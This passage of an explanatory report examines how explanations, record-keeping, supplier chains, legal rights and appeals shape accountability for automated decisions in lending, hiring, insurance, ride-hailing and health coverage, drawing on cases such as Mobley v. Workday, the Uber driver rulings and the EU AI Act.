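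The system gave no explanation, an ordinary one, such as a lack of experience, or a discriminatory one, such as "because Taylor is a woman". Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved. The user was always an organisation, either the company that was hiring or the hospital. Across the three studies, the results were as follows:

| What the story included | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the organisation using it |
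|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary explanation | No change | No change | No change |
| A discriminatory explanation | No change | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| The patient's death | Small increase | Small increase | Largest increase |

Blame therefore depended on whether the explanation revealed something wrong. An explanation on its own did not make the system look more blameworthy, a concern raised in the 2022 paper, or help people hold the humans responsible, as supporters of explainable AI had hoped. This gives an organisation a reason to prefer bland explanations.

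Participants whose comments treated the system as blameworthy blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did, so blaming the machine did not seem to protect the developer. But participants rated each actor separately and could give everyone the maximum, so the ratings do not show how people would divide a fixed amount of blame or compensation.

Other research gives mixed hints about how much people blame a system's users. Lima and colleagues cite an early study in which people blamed a machine's users less when it explained its mistake. They also cite research on self-driving cars, in which people held users more responsible when the car was partly autonomous and blamed developers more when it was fully autonomous. The findings on cars fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, since keeping a human involved also provides someone to blame. They do not show how people assign blame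 when that human has read an explanation.

These experiments did not test the two most important parts of the hypothesis. Nobody rated how much blame Taylor herself deserved, and the explanations gave reasons for the decision without telling her what she could have changed. The claim that counterfactuals shift blame to decision subjects is therefore still only an argument. No story included an individual employee who had reviewed the decision, so the experiments also cannot show whether an explanation makes such a person more likely to be blamed.

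Researchers could directly test how explanations and advice affect who is blamed. They could describe to participants a loan officer who approved a wrongful refusal, and vary whether she had seen an explanation and whether it revealed the error. In some versions, the applicant would also have received earlier advice on how to qualify. Participants would then divide 100 points of blame among the officer, the lender, the model's provider, the applicant and the system.

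### Blame and liability

Even a clear answer about whom people blame would not settle who is legally responsible, though the two can coincide. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that US regulations make pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it, and courts have consistently upheld this. For decisions about credit or jobs, the law and contracts usually assign duties to organisations, whichever employee the public blames. The Massachusetts settlement, for example, was with Earnest, not the employees who had picked the false reasons.

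Lima and colleagues warn that liability rules may meet resistance if they conflict with the public's sense of who is at fault. Because their participants blamed both developers and users, they suggest joint and several liability, under which several parties can be liable for the same harm, as a possible starting point. Participants also thought developers and users had a greater duty than the AI system to make sure its decisions were correct, and explanations made little difference to this view.

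## Studies of organisations: tracing a decision and dividing responsibility

Before anyone can divide liability for a refused loan, someone has to find out what happened. Finding this out depends on how organisations use explanations internally, what records they keep, and whether suppliers will share their records.

### Explanations for engineers

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for their 2020 paper *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Most of the explanations these organisations produced never reached the people affected by their models, and were instead used by machine learning engineers for debugging. An engineer might see that a loan model relies heavily on an applicant's customer number, and look for a fault in the data. That can prevent bad decisions, but it does not make the organisation answer to anyone outside the team.

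Practice has changed since this finding. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In studies from before 2022, staff mostly improvised their explanation methods. Since 2023, more companies have set explicit goals for explainability, checked them in internal audits, and assigned staff in finance and healthcare to design explanations with experts in the field. German practitioners described formal requirements from regulators, clients, risk managers and internal ethics policies. Many teams also adapt SHAP and LIME to show the inputs their audience cares about.

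The audience for explanations has therefore grown from engineers to clients, managers and auditors, but it still largely leaves out refused applicants. Companies tend to involve end users late and indirectly, through user researchers. Even then, the end user of a loan model is often the loan officer, not the applicant.

More formal procedures have not removed the problem of skill. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts from interpretability tools too much and explained away suspicious behaviour by their models. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same pattern. Data scientists often have no training in presenting SHAP results to compliance staff, and compliance staff struggle to turn policies into instructions for engineers. Designers and programme managers often end up coordinating between the two groups. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview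 study of people who build language systems, found no consensus among them on what explainability means.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) draws on case studies to describe the use of explanations as teamwork. Employees with different expertise need working time to interpret an explanation together, and a person has to convey the result to whoever the decision affects. A lender that buys an explanation tool also has to change its employees' jobs to include this work.

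Most of this evidence comes from interviews, which 106 of the 161 studies used, with an average of 27 participants. Three studies observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. An interviewee may describe the official procedure rather than the usual one, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The improvement since 2023 may also partly reflect a change in who is interviewed, because companies have created specialist jobs and the people in them are obvious choices for interviews. One researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought AI ethics had become more important, but that is still their perception.

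Deng and colleagues also left out studies that covered only public-sector developers, and five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft. Above all, researchers cannot learn from staff interviews whether an explanation ever led anyone to correct a wrong decision. To find out, they would have to follow individual cases through the organisation's files.

### What a model's explanation leaves out

A decision involves more than a model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* points out that a system may combine several models with business rules, blacklists and whitelists. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often begin outside the model, in its purpose or its designers' assumptions.

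Suppose a lender approves anyone with an estimated repayment probability above 0.75. In March its managers raise the threshold to 0.80 because they want to lend less. An applicant with an estimate of 0.76 would have got her loan in February, but she applies in April and the lender refuses her. A feature attribution would list her income and debts, as it would have in February. A counterfactual would show her how to reach 0.80, but not that the managers had raised the threshold, or why.

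Other causes of a refusal can be just as invisible in an explanation of the model:

- **Purpose.** Developers built the model to predict missed payments on one-year loans, and the lender uses it for five-year loans.
- **Data.** A clerk typed the applicant's income incorrectly, or the software replaced a missing value with an average.
- **Staff instructions.** Managers told underwriters to approve no more than a few applications that the model had rejected.
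- **Overrides.** The model approved the applicant, and an underwriter refused her anyway.

Someone in the organisation could be asked to account for each of these choices or mistakes. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would not help a forum find any of them, except perhaps the wrong income figure.

### Records for every stage

Cobbe and colleagues propose *reviewability*, which means that an organisation should keep records throughout the life of a system so that others can assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole.

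Cobbe and colleagues take the idea from English administrative law. When a court reviews a public body's decision, it generally asks whether the process was lawful rather than whether the result was right. The official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, use accurate facts, and not hand the decision to someone else, but has no general duty to give reasons. A reviewer can check much of the process, such as the choice of inputs, without understanding how a model works. Cobbe and colleagues think a similarly broad view would help in any sector, though they don't want to hold companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

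Their framework has four stages:

| Stage | Steps | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impact, procurement | The system's aim and justification; minutes of meetings; risk assessments and any changes they led to; contracts and checks on suppliers |
| Model building | Collecting data, preparing it, training, testing | The origin of the data; how developers handled missing values and chose proxies; methods they tried and dropped; test results and the definition of fairness they used |
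| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Manuals and staff training; the model version, inputs and output in each case; what staff saw and did; how the person learned of the decision; later checks for discrimination |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who audited the system, why, and what they found and repaired; what the organisation released, to whom and on what basis |

The framework also makes managers responsible for commissioning the system and approving developers' choices, developers for building it, and the staff who use it for how they reach decisions with it. In the decision-making stage, the organisation must record what people did, since daily practice often differs from the manual. For instance, a reviewer who read only Earnest's policy would have wrongly thought that its compliance officer was receiving the required certifications.

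Many gaps in the records occur because staff don't think to write something down, such as the reason for raising a threshold. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". They suspect that the attention paid to explaining models makes it worse by distracting organisations from the other things they should record.

Cobbe and colleagues argued for the framework but did not test it in an organisation. One of the field studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed gives it some support. The practitioners in that study had kept poor notes on how they constructed inputs and chose performance measures, and they later struggled to explain their models' outputs. Good records may therefore be necessary even to explain the model itself.

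### One refusal, traced backwards

Suppose an applicant once owed money on a phone bill. She paid the debt collector, but its ledger still lists the debt as unpaid. The collector reports this to a credit agency, which lowers her score. The lender's software, which it rents from a vendor, combines the score with her application into a rating, and the lender automatically refuses her because the rating is too low. An investigator would work backwards:

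| Organisation | What happened there | Record needed and who holds it | Who could correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | It refused her because her rating was below its threshold | The threshold on that day, any override and the refusal letter, all held by the lender | A reviewer at the lender, by reversing the refusal |
| Software vendor | Its model turned the agency's score and her application into a rating | The model version, held by the vendor; the settings, inputs and rating, held by the lender or on its account with the vendor | The vendor for a fault in its model; the lender for a wrong setting |
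| Score provider (the credit agency) | It gave her a low score because of an unpaid debt | The scoring model and her file as they stood that day, both held by the agency | The agency, by correcting her file and recalculating the score |
| Data supplier (the debt collector) | It reported a debt she had already paid | The payment ledger and a log of what it sent to the agency, both held by the collector | The collector, by correcting the ledger and telling the agency |

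Explanations help the investigator decide whom to ask next. An explanation of the vendor's model might show that the agency's score lowered the rating, and an explanation of the agency's model might show that a debt recorded as unpaid lowered the score. Neither can show that the debt was paid. An applicant who receives only the lender's explanation, "Your credit score is too low," learns where to look next but nothing about the mistake.

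For a correction to affect the decision, the collector must tell the agency, the agency must recalculate the score, and the lender must obtain the new score and reconsider the application. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to notify those it has sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This rule does not itself require a lender that receives the notice to reopen its decision.

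Correcting the data can also destroy evidence. If the agency overwrites her old file, it can no longer reproduce the score that led to the refusal, and she may be unable to prove that the mistake cost her the loan. The agency therefore has to keep the old version and mark it as superseded.

### Control without knowledge

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Michael Veale and Singh argue that separate organisations, linked by flows of data, often produce a result together, so no one organisation is responsible for the whole system. Each can see only part of the chain, and the researchers call the limit of its view an "accountability horizon".

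In the example, the agency knows how it calculates the score but has no say over the threshold. The lender controls that threshold and may not know how the score works. Only the collector can establish that its ledger is wrong, yet it may never learn that a lender refused someone because of the error. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling can make the agency answerable for the score, but it does not let the lender or the applicant see the collector's ledger.

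Suppliers may also refuse to share information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party whose intellectual property was protected. They recommend contracts that let a customer audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small lender that rents standard software may have to accept the vendor's.

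In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, an article from a New Zealand consultancy, Strydom (2026) warns employers that the product they configured is not always the one running, because vendors add features and buy other companies. An employer that records its own settings but not the vendor's updates may be unable to reconstruct a decision from the previous year.

### Can a vendor answer for hiring decisions?

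*Mobley v. Workday* tests how American law divides responsibility between a software provider and its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin considered whether discrimination law applies to Workday. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, so his claims that Workday's tools had an unlawful disparate impact could go ahead. The judge rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed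 his claims of intentional discrimination.

The court used the example of a spreadsheet to show where a vendor's responsibility ends. If an employer uses one to filter out everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. As Strydom reads the rulings, Workday may be responsible for what its own AI does, while screening by criteria that an employer chose is still the employer's act. In practice, telling the two apart may require detailed records.

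Mobley got this far without an explanation of any rejection. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a summary of the case, the court relied on the number and timing of the rejections. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which suggested that no human had read his application. The timing could suggest that software had rejected him, but not why.

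In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. It found that Mobley had adequately alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. In June 2026 Judge Lin also let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools make no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

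The plaintiffs have since had trouble getting records. They asked for the data on applicants that Workday's customers hold on its platform. The court refused in May 2026 because they had not shown that Workday controlled the data, and in July it found that Workday did not possess the data either. Each employer's data sits in a separate, password-protected account that Workday's contracts prevent it from freely accessing. The plaintiffs also cannot get Workday's bias tests of one tool. The court held that these were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

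Workday now cites gaps in the evidence to defend itself. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026, in which the company opposes a class action on behalf of potentially millions of applicants and asks the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Members of this group must have been assessed by Workday's AI features, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. It also points out that applicants reported the same experience, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

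That last comparison shows how little applicants can tell from the outside. It does not show that the features had no effect, because reports can be similar even when rejection rates differ. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. For now, a vendor can in principle be liable as an employer's agent, but no court has decided that Workday is liable or that its tools discriminate.

### What the AI Act will require

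The EU's AI Act tries to ensure that such records exist before a dispute begins. Its main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring, are as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | Describe the system's design, data and testing, and keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market |
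| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its life |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Provider | Tell deployers how to use the system and how to collect, store and interpret its logs |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Keep them for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
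| Supplier agreements (Article 25) | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI to assess credit | Describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain |

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those on AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the bodies drafting the technical standards missed deadlines in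 April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a customer that deploys an AI system can also become a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose. A lender that set up a general chatbot to screen loan applications would then have to provide the documentation itself. The original provider normally has to help, but the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, points to an exception for providers that expressly ruled out changing their product into a high-risk system. In that case, the lender could have all of a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

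The duties would help someone investigating the invented loan refusal to identify the vendor's model and find out how its developers tested it. But the Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification. It does not expressly require a lender to record why an underwriter overrode a rating, so those reasons could go unrecorded, as they did at Earnest. A debt collector that only reports payments is probably not a supplier of an AI system, so the investigator would have to rely on data protection law to reach its ledger. A scorecard designed entirely by hand, like Earnest's first one, may not count as AI.

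The documentation is also meant mainly for authorities. These articles give a refused applicant no right to read the logs, so she would have to use her separate rights to an explanation and to access her data.

### The price of good records

Records that let a regulator trace a decision also form a detailed file on everyone who applied. Cobbe and colleagues warn that this file could leak and expose sensitive information, and that it may be of interest to police or surveillance programmes. They recommend encryption, limits on access and a log of who viewed the records, though the log would also need protection.

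Deleting records early protects privacy but can destroy evidence needed for a complaint. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, but Earnest must keep documentation of its underwriting decisions for four years, and OQ waited more than five years for a ruling on her credit score. A lender that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the Act but be unable to explain a refusal to a court. It could reduce this conflict by keeping a small file on each decision, with the inputs, the model version, the threshold and any override, and deleting the rest sooner.

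Storage and staff time also cost money, and the burden is heavier for small firms. The EU acknowledged in its 2026 amendments that complying with the Act has been more burdensome than expected. The amendments simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies and drop a plan for a binding template for monitoring systems after sale. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply.

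Keeping more records does not necessarily make an organisation more accountable. A reviewer may be unable to find the few entries that matter if the organisation records everything, and incomplete records can lead her to the wrong culprit. Deng and colleagues report that some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, which gives staff a reason to write it. Practitioners also complain that nobody clearly owns the documents, that models change faster than anyone can update them, and that the work can become an exercise in compliance. Because records can be used against the organisation that keeps them, it has an incentive to write blandly or, as the ruling on Workday's bias tests suggests, to run its most revealing tests through its lawyers.

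An organisation could test its records by picking 20 old refusals at random and asking employees who had no part in them to reconstruct each decision, including what the suppliers contributed. It could note how many they managed to reconstruct, how long it took and which documents they opened. Regulators could ask for the results. The test would reveal missing records before an applicant needed them, identify paperwork the organisation could stop producing, and give researchers firmer evidence than interviews.

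## Rights in use: requests, complaints and appeals

The GDPR lets an applicant refused by a lender ask for her data and for an explanation. Few people seem to have asked in the regulation's early years, when Insurance Europe, the European insurers' association, reported that insurers in most national markets had received no requests for an explanation of an automated decision or for human intervention. Many people may not know they can ask. In a survey that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

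### Asking an insurer how it set a price

Researchers who want to know how companies respond have therefore had to arrange requests themselves. For *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers of seven Swedish home insurers ask how their premiums were set. These insurers held 90–95% of the market. Between December 2020 and May 2021, customers of 19 more insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland sent a translation of the same request. The request cited Article 15(1)(h) and asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as formulas or text. Only one customer wrote to each company, so that insurers would not notice they were being tested.

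| What the insurer did | Insurers, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Replied | 24 |
| Named at least one factor that affects the price | 21 |
| Explained the logic of using at least one factor | 4 |
| Gave a complete account of how it sets the price | 0 |

Insurers named the customer's address more often than any other factor. Some replies were generic, but one Danish insurer told its customer which discounts it had applied and what it had recorded about her home, such as the number of residents and the type of roof. A customer can check a reply like that for errors, which she cannot do with a bare list of factors.

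Several insurers denied that they had made an automated decision at all. One in Finland replied that a price is an offer rather than a decision, and another that an employee takes part in the calculation and makes the final decision. Others, especially in Poland and the Netherlands, cited business secrets. Some of these replies may have been legally sound. A home insurance premium may not affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, in which case the insurers that answered may have disclosed more than they had to. The clearest breaches were by the two insurers that never replied and the one that replied after the deadline. All the requests were made before the CJEU's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet*, which made secrecy a weaker excuse.

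One customer per company was too few to show whether an insurer would give everyone the same answer. Requests to German household insurers in spring 2021 suggest that it might not. Twelve customers wrote to 11 insurers, and two customers sent the same insurer identical requests. One received a list of factors. The other was told that the insurer sets a rate for each insured risk according to the area, multiplies it by the living space and then deducts any discounts. Four different employees had signed the two replies.

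The German customers were not experts in data protection or insurance, and none said they had ever used the right before. Researchers watched them look for the correct address for their requests, which for one insurer meant opening a long PDF in small print. Ten of the 11 insurers replied, but one sent a consent form for advertising. The customer of the insurer that did not reply telephoned after two months and learned that no employee read the mailbox for data protection requests. The most useful reply listed the factors with some of their weights, so the customer could see what might lower her premium.

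These customers had a legally worded template, and researchers encouraged many of them, so people who write on their own may fare worse. Nobody checked whether the insurers' replies were true or went on to dispute a premium, so the requests test only the informing stage of accountability. The requests also involved little money, and a person who has lost her income has a stronger reason to keep asking.

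### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Uber's drivers find passengers through its app, so they can no longer earn money there if Uber deactivates their accounts. Six drivers who had worked in the UK, and whom Uber had accused of fraud or other harmful activity, asked the company for their personal data and for information on how its systems matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, when they asked for more information, Uber gave them only a general description of the data in a PDF. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, asked about its "fraud probability score", the earnings profiles it made of them and how it allocated journeys.

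In a related case, four drivers challenged the deactivations themselves. Uber had accused them of fraud without speaking to them or hearing their side. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber answered that its software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialist team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The Amsterdam district court accepted this account and rejected the claim, as the law firm De Clercq explains.

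On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases, and the drivers won most of what they asked for. The court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The court held that Uber's trade secrets did not justify a complete refusal. It also held that drivers were entitled to receive their data in a structured, machine-readable format, and that a PDF did not meet this requirement.

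The appeal judges also looked more closely at the human review. Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but according to WageIndicator, it did not show that this was much more than a symbolic act. For three of the four drivers, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information, or the authority, to change the result.

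The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review team. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what reviewers had done in these cases.

The drivers won their case but did not immediately get their explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain the automated decisions to dismiss two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). ADCU, the union behind the case, said in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge had questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

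### The complaint of 171 French drivers

A separate group of Uber drivers in France went to a regulator instead of a court. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, submitted a collective complaint to CNIL, the French data protection authority. The association eventually represented 171 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation and CNIL cooperated with it.

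CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three fines that followed:

| Date of the decision | Fine | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failure to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Automated decisions about drivers and too little information about them |

The first fine partly concerned access requests. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that the Dutch authority found Uber had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to get their data. The German insurance customers had the same problem, but in Uber's case a regulator treated it as an offence.

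The 2026 fine, which the authority announced on 21 August, covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as appearing to take a detour to increase the fare. They also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

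Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that, according to the company, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and permanent deactivations were never automated. Uber also says few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension.

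The dispute over permanent deactivations is factual, and a court may yet settle it. On 8 October the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* stated that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that there was no final judicial decision. Uber is also contesting the two earlier fines. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced.

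Even if the fine stands, the drivers will not receive the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. More than six years after the complaint, the authority has penalised Uber, but the drivers have yet to obtain redress through the complaint.

### What drivers gained by acting together

Most people who receive an evasive reply have no practical way to enforce their rights, but the drivers had organisations that could keep pursuing their claims. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported the Amsterdam cases and returned to court when Uber did not comply. PersonalData.io helped the French drivers request data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work, and those requests eventually led to the Dutch investigation.

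Collective action also brought in a regulator, a forum with more power than a single driver. A driver can ask Uber why it blocked him but cannot easily find out whether anyone reviews such decisions in general. A regulator can demand internal evidence and examine the procedure that applies to all drivers. According to Social Europe, Worker Info Exchange has tried to give workers some of this overview by setting up a data trust that makes access requests on their behalf. If many drivers pool their records, they can compare fares, allocated journeys and reasons for deactivation.

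Uber argued in the first Amsterdam proceedings that drivers who organised to request their data were abusing data protection rights. The district court rejected this argument, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. The European Commission has proposed limits on access requests in its Digital Omnibus package. These limits could make the same argument more likely to succeed, for instance against a worker gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

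For the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposal on four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. According to Turki, they concluded that workers would find it harder to obtain similar results. Workers might have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help before they saw any data. The package's new version of Article 22 would also help Uber argue that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection.

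The exercise is a legal prediction by an institute with a clear interest in workers' rights, and judges might interpret the new wording narrowly. But the risk is real, because a driver usually wants his data to get his account back, and a company could describe that as an employment dispute. Organised requests would be most at risk, since a union's public campaign for better pay would make it easy to prove that the union had other purposes for requesting the data. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in November 2026.

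### Reasons that come with a complaint route

The drivers had to ask for reasons, dispute them and then find somewhere to complain. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, combines these steps. When a platform removes a user's post or suspends her account, it must send her a *statement of reasons* explaining which rule or law she allegedly broke, what facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how she can challenge the decision.

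She then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform must not decide her complaint by automated means alone. If she is still dissatisfied, she can go to a certified out-of-court body. The platform has to cooperate with that body in good faith, but it does not have to accept the result. She can also go to court.

Platforms have filed billions of statements of reasons in a public database. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 50 million (30%). In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

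These figures show that many people will contest decisions when complaining is easy. A user who can complain directly from the notice needs far less persistence than a driver who has to sue. Independent review is still rare by comparison, perhaps because many users do not know about it or do not think a deleted post is worth the effort.

It is harder to say how much the reasons contribute. Everyone who receives a statement of reasons also receives a way to complain, so the totals do not separate the effects of the two. Someone who knows her holiday photo is harmless may object without reading why the platform removed it.

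Independent reviewers see different cases than the platforms do, usually from people who persisted after a first rejection, so their higher reversal rate does not prove that they are better at finding mistakes. Their decisions are also not binding, so a user can win her dispute and still not get her post back.

### Refusals of medical care

Health insurance in the United States has better figures for tracking refusals through to reversal. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled people. Many require a patient's doctor to get approval before a treatment. Some insurers use algorithms in this process, but the published totals combine refusals that software influenced with those that staff made without it. The totals are therefore evidence of how people use an appeal system, but not of how accurate automated refusals are.

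KFF, a US health policy research organisation, analysed the data that insurers reported to the government for 2024. Insurers wholly or partly refused about 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of those they decided. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that came back to them on appeal. The number of reversals per 1,000 refusals is therefore

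$$1{,}000\times 0.115\times 0.807\approx 93$$

Of 1,000 refusals, about 115 lead to an appeal. The insurer reverses 93 of these refusals at least in part and upholds the other 22.

The insurer itself decides this first appeal, so organisations do sometimes reverse their own decisions in large numbers. But a reversal does not always mean that the insurer misjudged the information it had, since a doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it on appeal. The appeal works for the patient either way, but a regulator needs to know the cause to decide whether the insurer should improve its request form or change a faulty rule.

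### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The refusals that people appealed may differ from the ones they did not, so we cannot conclude that about 81% of all refusals were wrong. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, a helpful doctor or an urgent need. Others may give up because they are ill, do not know their rights or have found another treatment.

The figures alone leave almost every error rate possible. Suppose, to keep the calculation simple, that insurers reverse a refusal on appeal exactly when it was wrong. The total then depends on the 885 refusals that nobody appealed:

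| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Share of wrong refusals that patients got reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 100% |
| 20% | 270 | 34% |
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 807 | 11.5% |
| All | 978 | 9.5% |

The reversal rate among appeals is 80.7% in both the first and last rows, even though the appeal system corrects every mistake in the first and misses more than nine in ten in the last.

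To find the error rate, someone has to review a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, using refusals from one week in June 2019. The reviewers reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests for approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the share of appealed refusals that insurers overturn. The two figures come from different years, and an appeal can bring in evidence that was not in the original file, so the difference between them does not measure how many errors appeals miss. But it does illustrate how misleading treating appeals as a sample of all decisions can be.

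Platforms reversed 30% of the content moderation decisions that users challenged, but this does not mean that 30% of all their removals were wrong. A low reversal rate does not prove that an organisation decides well either, since its reviewers may defend their colleagues' decisions.

A reversal rate can also fall when explanations improve. Suppose an insurer sends clearer letters, and the number of appeals per 1,000 refusals rises from 115 to 300. Many of the new appeals come from people with less obvious cases, and the insurer overturns 180 refusals in total. The reversal rate falls from 81% to 60%, although almost twice as many patients get a refusal overturned. If the letters instead discouraged people with weaker cases from appealing, the rate would rise, but no more patients would get a refusal overturned. To find out whether its explanations help people contest its decisions, an organisation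 should therefore count justified reversals per 1,000 adverse decisions and compare that number with the errors it finds in a random sample.

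## Audits, public registers and regulators

A refused applicant sees only the decision in her own case, so she cannot draw a random sample of her lender's decisions. A regulator needs data on many decisions to learn how often the lender is wrong and whether its mistakes affect one group more than others. The regulator may also have to judge whether anyone should use the system at all.

### True reasons and unequal mistakes

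Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 800 people in each group would repay. Its model penalises short credit histories, which are more common in group B, including among people who would repay. Every refusal letter accurately states the reason.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
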